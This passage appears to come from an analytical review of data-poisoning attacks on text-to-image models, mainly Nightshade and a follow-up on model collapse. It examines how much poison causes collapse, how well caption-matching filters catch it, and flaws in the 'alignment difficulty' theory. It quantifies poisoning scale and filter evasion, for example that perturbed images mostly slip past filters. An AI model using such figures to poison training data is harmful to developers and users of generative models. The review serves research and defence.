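The first 10,000 samples produced most of the gain, and the next 20,000 added only 3.1 percentage points. At that rate, the model would need more than 100,000 further samples to get back to 90%.

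That target may be too high. In the five models with one poisoned concept, 99% of the training data was clean, but only 83.2% of the pictures of unpoisoned nouns passed. Some of the loss may come from the extra training itself. If the target is 83.2% instead, the 30,000 clean samples recovered about 63% of the loss.

General damage also seems easier to repair than the damage from a single successful attack. This fits the shared-matrix account of bleed-through, in which clean data undoes a shift common to all prompts more easily than one specific to a concept. Poisoned and unpoisoned nouns recovered at a similar rate here, which is expected if the 40 samples per concept left little concept-specific damage. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different models and tested success differently.

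Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the last clean version of the model is probably more efficient than repairing it. This requires a copy saved before the attack, and the developer loses whatever the model has learned since. The need to go back is obvious when the whole model collapses, whereas a developer might not notice for months that one concept was wrong. If the developer repeats the update with the same images after going back, the damage will return.

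### Filtering the data first

Developers could instead try to remove the poison before training. A common method scores how well each image fits its caption and discards the worst matches. According to Shan and colleagues, a filter that also discards 10% of the clean data catches 89% of mismatched-caption poison but only 47% of Nightshade's perturbed images.

This matters for the results above because four of the five columns in the table of utility scores come from mismatched captions. An attack on 500 concepts with 40 samples each uses 20,000 poison samples. If the filter worked equally well on them, about 2,200 would remain, or four or five per concept. The group's smallest many-concept attack used 4,000 samples, so the experiments don't show how much harm 2,200 would do.

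Perturbed images are harder to remove, and about 10,600 of the 20,000 would get through the same filter. Ding and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to discard half of these images would also discard 21% of the clean data. Filtering out the samples with the highest training loss did not work well either. In Shan and colleagues' tests on single concepts, it caught 47% of the perturbed images but reduced attack success by less than 5%, because the remaining 159 of 300 samples were still more than enough for the attack to work.

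That reasoning may not apply to a many-concept attack with only 40 samples per concept, where removing half of the poison could make a larger difference. Neither study trained a model on filtered data after an attack on hundreds of concepts. Both tested general-purpose filters, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a filter designed to recognise this kind of perturbation might work better.

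## Does the published theory explain the collapse?

Ding and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of general collapse based on a score called alignment difficulty (AD), which they calculate from the training data alone. A high score is meant to show that the text-image pairs are hard to learn. They argue that poisoning many concepts raises AD until no practical model can learn the data, and that the model then produces meaningless images for prompts in general. In their experiments, AD rises as models get worse, but mainly because it measures how much of the data is mismatched.

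### Two graphs and a map between them

Real image generators have many cross-attention layers, and their details differ between models, so the group studied a simplified version. In this version, each text embedding is a point in a graph, and the line between any two points has a weight that reflects how similar the texts are. The image embeddings form a second, similar graph. Cross-attention is a map from the text graph to the image graph, and it must take the point for "dog" to a point that represents a picture of a dog.

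Each training pair is an anchor that fixes which image a particular text should map to. Other texts should map to images that fit them, by some general measure of how well texts and images match, and texts that are close together should map to images that are close together. The model needs training pairs because the available measures of closeness are noisy.

AD measures how badly the training pairs fit these principles. For $N$ pairs, each with an image $x_i$ and a text $y_i$, it is

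$$AD = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k} \left| D_{\text{img}}(x_i, x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i, y_k) \right|$$

The first sum, the text-image term, averages the distance between each image and its own text. The second, the structural term, compares each image-text pair with every other pair and grows when two images are similar but their captions are not, or vice versa. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

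The group uses cosine distances between CLIP embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sets $\lambda$ to 0.8. Clean data from LAION-Aesthetics then gives

$$0.8 \times 0.514 + 0.2 \times 0.149 = 0.441$$

The text-image term supplies 93% of this total.

The formula adapts one from *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which matches the words in a sentence with the objects in a picture without labels showing which belong together. The method searches for the matching with the smallest total mismatch. It needs both terms because comparing words with objects one at a time can't show which book "a red book on the blue desk" refers to when the picture contains several books and desks. But comparing relations alone could match a boy and a girl with a football and a basketball, because the boy and girl are about as similar to each other as the two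 balls are.

Ding's group dropped the search for the lowest-cost matching, since the training data already fixes which text goes with which image. AD is therefore the cost of the data's own matching, which may be far above the minimum. The group took the weight of 0.8 from Chen and colleagues, who had chosen it for a different task. However, AD still rises with the number of poisoned concepts at a weight of 0.5.

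A high AD does not always mean that data is hard to learn. Suppose someone swapped the words "dog" and "cat" in every caption of a dataset, and swapped all the other concepts in similar pairs. Almost every image would then be far from its text, so AD would be high. But a generator that starts from random weights has not yet learned which words go with which pictures, so the swapped data would be about as consistent for it as the original.

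AD makes more sense for a model that has already learned the right associations and would have to unlearn them. For that case, the group proposes a weighted average of the old data's AD and the new data's AD, but it does not estimate the weight and reports only the new data's AD.

### What the group proved and what it conjectured

The group's Theorem 4.2 assumes that concepts are perfectly separated from one another and that each poisoned concept has the same number of poison samples. Under these assumptions, some arrangement of the poison makes AD rise with the number of poisoned concepts.

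The proof, in the extended version of Ding and colleagues' paper, allows only distances of 0 and 1. Two texts or two images are 0 apart if they belong to the same concept and 1 apart otherwise. The text-image distance is 0 for a clean pair and 1 for a poison sample. The table applies these rules to an attack that pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats.

| Samples compared | Text distance | Image distance | Disagreement |
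|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog and clean dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean dog and clean boat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean dog and poison sample | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean cat and poison sample | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean boat and poison sample | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that each concept has $n$ samples and that the attacker replaces $m$ of them in each of $C_P$ concepts, with a different destination for each concept. Clean data has an AD of 0 under these rules. The poison raises it to at least

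$$\lambda\,\frac{m\,C_P}{N} + 4(1-\lambda)\,\frac{m(n-m)\,C_P}{N^2}$$

Both terms grow with $C_P$, which proves the theorem. The first term is 0.8 times the poison share, $mC_P/N$. The second term, which comes from the structural part of AD, equals the first multiplied by $(n-m)/N$, a factor below 0.2% with 500 equally common concepts. The theorem therefore shows little more than that adding mismatched pairs increases the mismatched share of the data.

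The group connects its proof to the pictures a model produces only through two conjectures. Conjecture 4.1 covers attacks on a single concept. A small amount of poison barely changes AD, so the model should learn the false association as easily as it would learn a true one, and other concepts should be unaffected. The group calculates that AD can rise by only about 0.008 if 1% of the data is poison. In its test with five models poisoned this way, AD averaged 0.444, about 0.003 above the clean value.

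The explanation for the collapse itself is Conjecture 4.3, under which alignment difficulty (AD) exceeds what the model can learn once enough concepts are poisoned. The model then maps each text to a weighted average of the images associated with it, and that average may show nothing recognisable.

The group gives no threshold for collapse and says it would depend on the model's design and the embeddings. It also has no way to measure how much a model can learn other than by seeing whether the model collapses, which makes the conjecture hard to refute. On CIFAR-10, for example, AD rose from 0.138 to 0.433 without a collapse, but the conjecture can explain this by assuming that the model was still under its limit.

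The averaging step is also doubtful. The simplified map links each text to one image, so it can only average contradictory examples. A real diffusion model starts from random noise and can draw different things for the same prompt. If 60% of the "apple" images in its training data show apples and 40% show hats, it can sometimes draw an apple and sometimes a hat. Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10, where the model still drew the right class 43% of the time after an attack on all ten classes. A model that can't learn its data might still produce averages, but the theory doesn't establish when.

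### How closely AD follows the poison share

The group cites the correlation between AD and the trained models' quality as support for its theory. The table shows AD and utility for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Utility measures quality as the share of pictures that passed the CLIP and aesthetics tests.

| Poison | Concepts | Poison share | Text-image term | Structural term | AD | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
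| None | 0 | 0% | 0.514 | 0.1493 | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| Mismatched captions | 100 | 8% | 0.551 | 0.1475 | 0.470 | 57.6% |
| Mismatched captions | 250 | 20% | 0.608 | 0.1463 | 0.515 | 41.6% |
| Mismatched captions | 500 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.1440 | 0.592 | 35.6% |
| Perturbed images | 100 | 8% | 0.520 | 0.1478 | 0.446 | 66.3% |
| Perturbed images | 250 | 20% | 0.531 | 0.1445 | 0.453 | 55.2% |
| Perturbed images | 500 | 40% | 0.547 | 0.1369 | 0.465 | 47.3% |

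With mismatched captions, the text-image term rises almost exactly in a straight line, by about 0.47 per unit of poison share. At a share of 40%, the line gives 0.514 + 0.47 × 0.4 = 0.702, and the measured value is 0.703. The rise is linear because the term is an average over pairs. A clean pair contributes 0.514 on average and a mismatched pair about 0.98, so each replacement adds the same amount on average.

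The other image collections show the same pattern. On ImageNet, the term rises by 0.52 to 0.54 per unit of poison share. For CIFAR-10, the group set the text-image distance to 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the term equal to the poison share. With all ten classes poisoned, 30,000 of the 80,000 training samples had false labels, so the term is 0.375.

The group attributes the collapse to "entanglement", in which each concept becomes linked to the texts and images of many others until the model can no longer keep them apart. The structural term should be more informative here, because it is the part of AD that could reflect such links. But it falls slightly as more concepts are poisoned, whereas it rises in the setting of Theorem 4.2.

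Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. The destinations were random, so their effects on the structure may partly cancel out. The clean data also already has a complicated structure, and the poison adds relatively strong associations between texts and images to it. Both are plausible, but if they are right, AD does not detect the entanglement that supposedly causes the collapse.

The group also calculated the structural score of individual samples. The scores had almost the same distribution for perturbed-image poison as for clean data, so the group concluded that developers could not use the score to filter out the poison. The result gives little reason to think that the score measures what makes the poison harmful.

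In a rough check across the seven datasets in the table, AD has no clear advantage over the poison share in predicting the loss of utility. Spearman's rank correlation with that loss is 0.89 for AD and 0.90 for the poison share, with tied shares given their average rank. The ordinary linear correlation is 0.75 for AD and 0.83 for the poison share. Seven results are too few to show which predictor is better.

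The group's test with rarer words doesn't help separate the two. Poisoning rare nouns gave an AD of 0.599, compared with 0.592 for common nouns, and did similar damage. The group treats this as further evidence that AD is strongly tied to model quality. But mismatched poison made up 40% of the data in both cases, so the two AD values were bound to be close.

### Where AD gets the damage wrong

AD does help explain the damage when the poison share is fixed. With 100, 250 or 500 poisoned concepts, mismatched captions have a higher AD than perturbed images and do more damage. The group uses this to explain why an attacker using perturbed images must poison more concepts to do the same damage.

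The explanation fails when the number of concepts differs. Perturbed images for 500 concepts have a lower AD than mismatched captions for 100 (0.465 against 0.470), but they leave the model with lower utility (47.3% against 57.6%). Perturbed images for 250 concepts also have a lower AD than those mismatched captions and do slightly more damage. Changing $\lambda$ can't correct either comparison, because both terms of AD are lower for the perturbed images.

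The error is also large. Perturbed images for 500 concepts raise AD by 0.024 and reduce utility by 41 percentage points. The same number of mismatched attacks raises AD by 0.151, more than six times as much, but reduces utility by only 53 points.

This is probably because AD relies on CLIP. Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade's perturbations had little effect on the features that image-text matching models extract, perhaps because those models focus on broader features. CLIP still extracts dog-like features from a perturbed picture of a dog, so AD largely fails to capture the false association that the generator learns.

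Treating each perturbed image as a picture of its destination concept would not solve the problem. Perturbed images and mismatched captions would then have about the same AD, but mismatched captions did more damage at every number of concepts tested.

AD also doesn't depend on the model, so the same training data gets the same score whichever generator uses it. With 100 concepts poisoned by mismatched captions, AD was 0.470 for all three existing models, but utility ranged from 18.1% to 57.6%. For the model trained from scratch, increasing the number of poisoned concepts from 250 to 500 raised AD from 0.516 to 0.592, while utility went up by one point.

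The group warns against comparing absolute AD values between image collections, because the values depend on the embeddings and on how the distances are spread. Clean LAION-Aesthetics data has an AD of 0.441 and clean ImageNet data has an AD of 0.354, so no single value signals danger in every collection. The formula also doesn't cover further training of a model that is already poisoned, so it can't be used to predict how quickly clean data would repair a collapsed model.

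The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 don't look much like a model passing a limit, either. If a model could learn its data until AD reached some threshold, utility should fall little below that threshold and much more above it. With mismatched captions, utility fell by 31 points over the first 0.029 increase in AD and by only 22 points over the next 0.122.

Any threshold would therefore have to be very low. With one poisoned concept, AD was 0.444 and 83.2% of the pictures of unpoisoned nouns passed the CLIP test. With 100 concepts poisoned by perturbed images, AD was 0.446 and 71.7% passed. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a difference of 0.002 in AD seems far too small to explain the gap.

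### Why the theory does not produce bleed-through

The theorem treats any two concepts as either identical or completely separate. An attack on "dog" should therefore damage "puppy" equally if the two count as the same concept, and leave it intact if they don't. Neither case produces the pattern the Nightshade group measured, in which damage declines gradually with distance from the poisoned concept.

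Conjecture 4.1 implies that unpoisoned concepts survive a single attack. The group's test of single attacks seems to support this, but the result is an average over 500 unpoisoned nouns, so an attack that completely ruined five of them would lower it by less than one percentage point.

The assumption of separate concepts also undermines the explanation of general collapse. In the table of distances, a clean boat sample never conflicts with the poison sample about dogs and cats, and its own text-image distance is 0. By the group's formula for individual samples, a concept that is neither a target nor a destination therefore keeps a difficulty of 0, however many other concepts the attacker poisons. But the theory needs to explain why such concepts fail. In the experiments, the destinations apparently came from the same list as the poisoned nouns, so the nouns on the other list were neither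 targets nor destinations, and the model still failed on them.

AD can describe partial similarity when the distances come from real embeddings, but the predicted effect on a neighbouring concept is tiny. In the Nightshade group's distance test, the 300 poison samples could change the structural score of a clean puppy sample by at most about 0.003, or 0.0006 after applying the weight of 0.2. Yet they produced a failure rate of 88% for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 from the target, which the shared value matrix explains better.

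*Awakening the Hydra*, a paper from outside Chicago, extends the theory in a different direction. It starts from the same idea of alignment, but attributes the collapse to contradictory training signals and to overlap between the attention patterns of different concepts. It describes a single word pulled towards several incompatible images, which can happen when attackers choose their destinations independently. In the experiments by Ding's group, each poisoned word had only one destination, so the contradiction was between that destination and the word's clean images.

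### Damage to coarse features

Shan and colleagues had earlier suggested another cause: cumulative damage to the coarse features that a model draws first and that many concepts share. For example, an attack that makes "dog" prompts start from the wrong outline could also change weights that the model uses to draw goats and foxes.

This idea could explain both bleed-through and general collapse. Close neighbours share many features with the target, so one attack would damage them badly, while distant concepts share only the broadest features and would fail only after many attacks. It could also explain why poisoned and unpoisoned nouns did about equally badly in the collapsed models, since both would depend on the same damaged features.

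The idea also fits the lack of visible damage to distant concepts after one attack, since the distance test could hardly detect a very small effect. If each attack raised the failure rate of distant concepts by only 0.1 percentage points and the effects simply added up, 500 attacks would raise it by 50 points.

There is little direct evidence, however. Shan and colleagues tested their idea by poisoning more concepts and measuring the model's overall performance, which would fall under almost any explanation. They also suggested that mismatched pairs corrupt cross-attention and make it harder for the model to learn how texts and images correspond, which is close to the account Ding's group later formalised. They left further analysis of the cause to future work.

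Each attention map from Ding and colleagues averages the attention over all the denoising steps, so it doesn't show whether the collapse starts while the model is still forming the coarse features.

Researchers could test this by splitting the denoising steps between a clean model and a collapsed one. The clean model would run the first steps and pass the partly denoised latent to the collapsed model, which would finish the image. The researchers would then repeat the test with the models in the opposite order. Either model can continue from the other's latent because versions of the same model share an autoencoder.

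If the damage is mainly to coarse features, images should be much better when the clean model starts them and the collapsed model finishes them than when the order is reversed. If both orders produce noise, damage to coarse features can't be the whole explanation. AD doesn't predict the result, because it describes only the training data, not the steps of generating an image.

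## Is it the number of concepts or the amount of poison that does the damage?

The Chicago group attributes general collapse to the number of poisoned concepts. But in its experiments, every extra concept also added more poison, so the collapse might come from the total number of false training pairs instead. The group has published no experiment that separates the two, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Tests on small image collections point to the number of concepts, but poisoned and unpoisoned words suffered nearly equal damage, which looks more like the effect of a large amount of bad data.

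### How much of the training data was poison

If an attack uses $m$ poison samples for each of $C$ concepts, and the developer also trains on $n$ clean samples, the poison share is

$$\frac{mC}{mC + n}$$

The table shows how this applies to the main experiments. Ding and colleagues kept the training set at 50,000 pairs, so poisoned pairs replaced clean ones, whereas Shan and colleagues added poisoned pairs to a fixed number of clean pairs.

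| Experiment | Concepts | Poison samples | Clean samples | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, existing models | 100 | 4,000 | 46,000 | 8% |
| | 250 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| | 500 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40% |
| Shan and colleagues, SDXL | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 (or 50,000) | 9% (or 17%) |
| | 250 | 25,000 | 100,000 (or 50,000) | 20% (or 33%) |
| | 500 | 50,000 | 100,000 (or 50,000) | 33% (or 50%) |
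| Shan and colleagues, trained from scratch | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| | 250 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| | 500 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% |

The SDXL rows have two values because the Nightshade paper gives 100,000 clean pairs in its main text and 50,000 in its appendix. The follow-up paper cites 50,000 as the earlier figure, which is weak evidence for the higher shares.

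Even the lower shares are large by Shan and colleagues' own standard. They call Nightshade surprising because damaging an image classifier in general usually requires poisoning about 20% of its training data, while one Nightshade attack on SDXL needs only about 0.1%. But the 250 attacks that left SDXL worse than a generator from 2017 together made up at least 20% of the update.

The model trained from scratch is stronger evidence that the number of concepts does the damage. With only 5% poison, its CLIP score fell almost two thirds of the way from the clean model's score to the score for pure noise, so serious damage doesn't require a training set full of false pairs.

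The follow-up's from-scratch runs add less evidence because they used much more poison. The paper's alignment-difficulty figures support the reading that each concept received 120 poison samples, not 40. With 500 poisoned concepts, the average mismatch between images and captions was 0.703, the same as in the 50,000-pair set with 40% poison. At 40 samples per concept, poison would have made up 13% of the training set, and the mismatch would have been about 0.58.

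The group can defend the high shares by noting that developers often update existing models, and when they do, an attacker only has to reach a large part of the new data. Still, a 20% share means that one in five newly collected images is poisoned.

Training from scratch on a full-size dataset would take far more poison samples. Shan and colleagues found a ratio of 2% of the related clean data. At that ratio, an attack on a concept with 986,000 related samples would need about 20,000 poison samples, and 500 such attacks would need about ten million. That is less than 2% of a dataset of 600 million pairs, but the estimate assumes that a ratio found on a dataset hundreds of times smaller still holds. The group calls poisoning on the scale of millions of images unrealistic for an attacker without special resources.

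### The missing comparison

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the amount of poison constant and varying the number of concepts. The table shows how many poison samples each concept would then receive in a set of 50,000 pairs. The experiments covered only the two combinations in bold, plus one with 250 concepts and 10,000 samples.

| Total poison | 10 concepts | 100 concepts | 500 concepts |
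|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (8%) | 400 each | **40 each** | 8 each |
| 20,000 (40%) | 2,000 each | 200 each | **40 each** |

If the number of concepts matters, damage to unpoisoned words should grow from left to right within a row. If only the amount of poison matters, the damage should stay the same across each row and grow from the top row to the bottom one. Neither paper includes a run that would show which is true, nor do the appendices to the extended version of Ding and colleagues' study. *Awakening the Hydra* attributes the collapse to "large-scale concept injection", which fits both explanations.

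Two of the Nightshade group's models allow a rough comparison. SDXL with 100 poisoned concepts and the from-scratch model with 1,000 both had a poison share of about 9%, using the main text's figure for SDXL. SDXL's CLIP score fell 46% of the way to the score for noise, and the from-scratch model's fell 82%. More concepts did more damage at the same share, but the from-scratch model also saw ten times as many poison samples. When both models had the same number of poisoned concepts, SDXL had the higher poison share and was damaged more, as expected if the share matters. The models also differ in design and training history, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

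The closest the group came to a concentrated attack on this kind of data was a set of five models, each with one poisoned concept. With 1% poison, scores on the CLIP test for unpoisoned nouns were about 7 percentage points lower. Spreading 8% poison over 100 concepts, with mismatched captions, lowered the scores for unpoisoned nouns by 24 points.

The narrow attack therefore did more than twice as much damage relative to the amount of poison. This is the opposite of what the group's explanation implies, although the extra training may account for some of the 7 points.

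On ImageNet, by contrast, unpoisoned classes lost only about one point when Ding and colleagues poisoned ten classes, which made 10% of the pairs used for further training false. The damage became severe only when more than half of the data was false. However, this training set had just 5,000 images, so the ten attacks used 500 false pairs, compared with 4,000 in the smallest many-concept attack on Stable Diffusion.

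The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that the amount of poison alone is not enough to make a model collapse. With all ten classes poisoned, the training set contained 30,000 false pairs, more than any of the 50,000-pair sets contained. The model still did not collapse, though it had only ten prompts to learn.

The group could object that a concentrated attack is artificial. Artists who use Nightshade independently would target different concepts and each add some poison, so in practice the number of poisoned concepts and the total amount of poison would rise together. A developer who wants to know whether hundreds of such attacks are dangerous doesn't need to know which of the two causes the damage.

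The answer matters to a developer choosing a defence. Suppose a filter removes half of the poison from an attack on 500 concepts. If the amount of poison does the damage, the filter should help about as much as stopping half of the attackers. If the number of concepts does, the filter may help very little, because all 500 concepts would still be poisoned.

### Why did untargeted words do as badly as targeted ones?

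When mismatched captions poisoned 100 concepts, 63.8% of pictures of the poisoned nouns passed the CLIP test, compared with 65.6% of those of all other nouns. The gap is within sampling error, since the first figure comes from only 500 pictures.

A rough calculation shows how little the individual attacks achieved. In the models with one poisoned concept, where the attack clearly worked, 11.6% of the pictures of that concept still passed. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the pictures of poisoned nouns failed in this way and that the rest did as well as pictures of other nouns. Then

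$$0.638 = 0.116\,s + 0.656\,(1 - s)$$

which gives $s \approx 0.03$. Being a target therefore added very little to the damage that every word suffered.

This assumes that both groups of nouns were equally easy to draw before the attack. The poisoned nouns came from the 500 most frequent in the training captions, while more than half of the comparison nouns came from a second list of apparently less common ones. If common nouns are easier to draw, the attack damaged the poisoned nouns more than the comparison nouns, even though their scores are similar. The group could check this by reporting the clean model's results for each list.

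With perturbed images, the poisoned nouns scored about 9 points higher than the others. That gap is more than twice the sampling error, even if the five pictures of each noun always succeed or fail together. One possible reason is that a perturbed photo of a dog still contains much correct information about dogs. At the usual rate for "dog", 50,000 clean pairs would include about 50 dogs, so adding 40 perturbed photos would nearly double the number of dog pictures the model trains on. But the advantage had disappeared by 250 concepts, when poisoned nouns scored 60.4% and the others 62.5%.

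If false pairs harm the whole model whichever words they contain, shuffling the captions of 4,000 ordinary images should do similar damage without targeting any concept. The group's theory of entangled concepts also predicts damage to every word. But shuffled captions would pair "dog" with a hat in one case and a boat in another, so the model would have no consistent false association to learn. If the damage were just as severe, we wouldn't need poisoned concepts to explain the collapse.

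A clean comparison model helps rule out a simpler explanation, that any further training on web images damages the model. According to Ding and colleagues, the clean version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their main results was also trained further, but without poison. If that training lasted as long and used the same learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, then neither the extra training nor the ordinary LAION images can explain the collapse.

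The settings may not have matched, since the paper gives a learning rate (0.00004) only for the poisoned models. The clean model's 90% pass rate also can't be used to judge damage from training, because the group set the CLIP threshold so that a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 would pass 90% of the time.

The models with one poisoned concept give a reason to doubt the comparison with 90%. They lost 7 points across 500 unpoisoned nouns. In the distance test on SDXL, a single attack with 300 samples did damage equivalent to losing about 2% of concepts, less than a third as much. Either the damage from a single attack spreads further in Stable Diffusion 1.5, or further training itself lowered these models' scores by several points. If further training lowered the scores, the many-concept attacks did somewhat less damage than the comparison implies.

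The clean comparison also lacks the unusual images in the poisoned sets. The mismatched poison consisted of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the perturbed poison contained artificial pixel patterns. A model might learn to reproduce such patterns for every prompt, regardless of the captions.

The scores for visual appeal are compatible with this. With 500 poisoned concepts, 72.1% of pictures passed the aesthetics test after the attack with perturbed images, compared with 76.6% after the attack with mismatched captions, even though the perturbed images did less harm to how well pictures matched their prompts. Researchers could test the idea by perturbing photos of dogs towards other photos of dogs, which would produce images with similar patterns but teach no false association.

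### Could overlapping bleed-through be enough?

If hundreds of attacks leave almost every word close to a poisoned one, that closeness may be enough to explain the collapse without general damage. In the distance test, 70 of 2,000 concepts (3.5%) were within a distance of 9 of the target, and 18 (0.9%) were within 6. If an attacker picks concepts at random from a similar list, the expected number of poisoned concepts within either distance of a given word is the number of attacks multiplied by the percentage for that distance.

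| Poisoned concepts | Expected within 6 | Expected within 9 | Chance of none within 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 250 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 0.01% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 17.5 | Almost 0% |

With 250 poisoned concepts, an average word has about nine of them within a distance of 9 and two within 6. In the distance test, 100 poison samples caused a failure rate of 69% for words at distances of 3 to 6, and 22% at 6 to 9. Several such attacks could easily ruin an untargeted word, so overlap between attacks could account for much of the fall in SDXL's average scores.

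The calculation assumes that the poisoned nouns have as many neighbours as the targets in the distance test, and that the damage from separate attacks accumulates. But real words are unevenly spread. A word for a kind of dog may have dozens of close neighbours and a word for an unusual object hardly any, so more words would escape damage than the last column suggests. Attacks towards different destinations might also partly cancel each other out.

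Overlap explains the follow-up's results less well. With 100 poisoned concepts, about 40% of the unpoisoned nouns should have had no poisoned concept within a distance of 6, while every poisoned noun was attacked directly. If bleed-through caused the damage, the poisoned nouns should have scored much worse, but the two groups scored almost the same. Poisoning a noun therefore seems to have had little effect on that noun, so it is unlikely to have ruined the noun's neighbours.

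This argument doesn't apply to Shan and colleagues' models. They used 100 perturbed images per concept, enough for most single attacks to succeed, and they don't report separate scores for poisoned and unpoisoned words. Overlap might explain much of the damage there even if it doesn't explain the damage from the weaker attacks in the follow-up.

The best evidence in the earlier study against overlap as the cause of the damage is "seashell", whose picture was noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts although the word lies far from most others. The strength of this evidence depends on how isolated the word is. If all its poisoned neighbours were at distances of 6 to 9, about 12 would be needed to raise the failure rate to 90%. An average word would have about 13 neighbours in that band with 500 poisoned concepts, but only 6 or 7 with 250. "Seashell" should have fewer, so overlap alone would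 probably leave many of its pictures intact at 250. However, the paper shows only one picture of it for each number of poisoned concepts, and a single bad picture could occur even at a moderate failure rate.

In the follow-up, Ding and colleagues call "seashell" and "balloon" unrelated to every poisoned concept, based on the 4.8 cut-off. That cut-off doesn't rule out bleed-through, unless the two studies measured distance on different scales.

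The cut-off of 4.8 may not be on the same scale as the distance test, because the cut-off comes from CLIP's text encoder and the test used the text-embedding space of SDXL, which has two encoders. If SDXL's distances combine both encoders and each contributes equally, they would be about 1.4 times as large as those from one encoder. A cut-off of 4.8 would then correspond to 6.8 in the distance test, where the failure rate was 22%. The scales would have to differ by a factor of about 1.9 for the cut-off to correspond to 9, beyond which damage was hard to detect. Measuring the same pairs of words with both models would show how the scales compare.

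A stricter cut-off would leave too few words to test. By the calculation above, almost no words are more than 9 away from every concept in a 500-concept attack. With 100 concepts, about 25 of the 900 unpoisoned nouns would be that far away. Concentrating the same amount of poison on ten concepts would leave about 70% of words that far away, so the missing comparison would also be a much better test of whether damage reaches unrelated words.

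### What the scores can and can't show

In the follow-up, pictures from the clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CLIP score of 0.273, with a standard deviation of 0.028. Many good pictures therefore scored only slightly above the threshold of 0.236.

A small decline in every picture can lower the pass rate as much as a complete failure in some of them. If the scores follow a bell curve and every score drops by one standard deviation, the pass rate falls from about 91% to 63%. This is close to the 65.6% for unpoisoned nouns after an attack on 100 concepts. The attack may have ruined a quarter of the pictures or made most of them slightly worse. A plot of all the scores before and after the attack would show which happened.

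Ding and colleagues inspected images by eye and considered the threshold fair. Their aesthetics test is a useful second check, but it also relies on CLIP, so a weakness in CLIP's image features could affect both measures.

Together, the two tests don't suggest that most of the failed pictures were noise. The published percentages imply the following split for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 concepts poisoned by mismatched captions.

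| Result | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 35.6% |
| Passed aesthetics only | 41.0% |
| Passed CLIP only | 0.1% |
| Failed both | 23.3% |

The largest group of images looked appealing but didn't match the prompt. If the aesthetics test catches meaningless pictures as reliably as the researchers suggest, most of these were clear pictures of the wrong thing. The researchers' strongest evidence against this is that most of the attention maps they inspected looked like noise. The aesthetics test may also give high scores to attractive patterns without a subject.

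Knowing what these pictures show would help explain the collapse. If a prompt for "turtle" produces what a nearby word was poisoned to produce, bleed-through is the likely cause. If it produces unrelated objects or patterns, the damage is more general.

The claim that SDXL's output comes close to random noise depends on other measures. With 500 poisoned concepts, the model's average CLIP score was almost as low as that of noise. But a sharp picture of the wrong object also gets a low CLIP score, so the low average could also mean that hundreds of individual attacks succeeded.

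FID should distinguish them because it doesn't depend on the prompts. The objection in the follow-up that FID measures visual quality poorly matters less here, since even a crude measure should separate photographs from noise.

The more serious problem is the score of 49.4 for random noise. In the meme experiments by researchers at CISPA and elsewhere, a poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 reached an FID of 160.3, also measured against MSCOCO photographs. That model had learned to draw cartoon-like memes, which should still resemble photographs more than noise does. That study's smaller sample inflates FID, but its clean model scored only 40.4, so sample size can't explain most of the difference.

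A higher score for noise would change the interpretation considerably. SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 47.4 with 500 poisoned concepts. That is 94% of the way to noise if noise scores 49.4, but only 22% if noise scores 160.

The group could answer that an unusual method of calculation may have lowered the scores for both noise and the collapsed model, so the similarity between them would still be meaningful. The clean model's score of 15.0 doesn't suggest an unusual method, but publishing the noise images and the code would settle this. Without the noise benchmark, the more than threefold rise in FID is still good evidence of serious damage, but the evidence that SDXL's images had become something like noise is mainly the few examples in the paper.

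## Has anyone outside the original group confirmed the collapse?

No outside group appears to have published an attempt to repeat the Chicago collapse experiments. The closest outside test is *Awakening the Hydra* (May 2026), by Kai Wang and colleagues at Yangzhou University and three other Chinese universities. They found that Stable Diffusion drew attacked concepts less reliably as their number grew, although most attack methods did little harm to visual quality. They also produced a model that held 500 false associations and still worked well on ordinary prompts.

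### Who has tested what

The two papers that report general collapse share four authors: Shawn Shan, Wenxin Ding, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao. The follow-up's only other author, Cathy Li, had not worked on Nightshade.

Shan, Zheng and Zhao also co-wrote a later study of a different attack, *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the researchers poisoned 25 concepts at once by causing the software that captions training images to mislabel them.

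| Work | Team | Most concepts attacked in one model | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Chicago | 1,000 | Output for prompts in general |
| Ding and colleagues | Chicago | 500 | Output for targeted and untargeted nouns |
| Wu and colleagues | Chicago | 25 | Success on the targets |
| *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* | CISPA and others | 1 | Success on the target and spread to other prompts |
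| Duan and colleagues (Nightshade runs) | Zhejiang and others | 1 | Success on the target |
| *Awakening the Hydra* | Yangzhou and others | 500 | Output with and without a trigger word |

Independent support is therefore much better for attacks on single concepts, including their spread to other prompts, than for general collapse.

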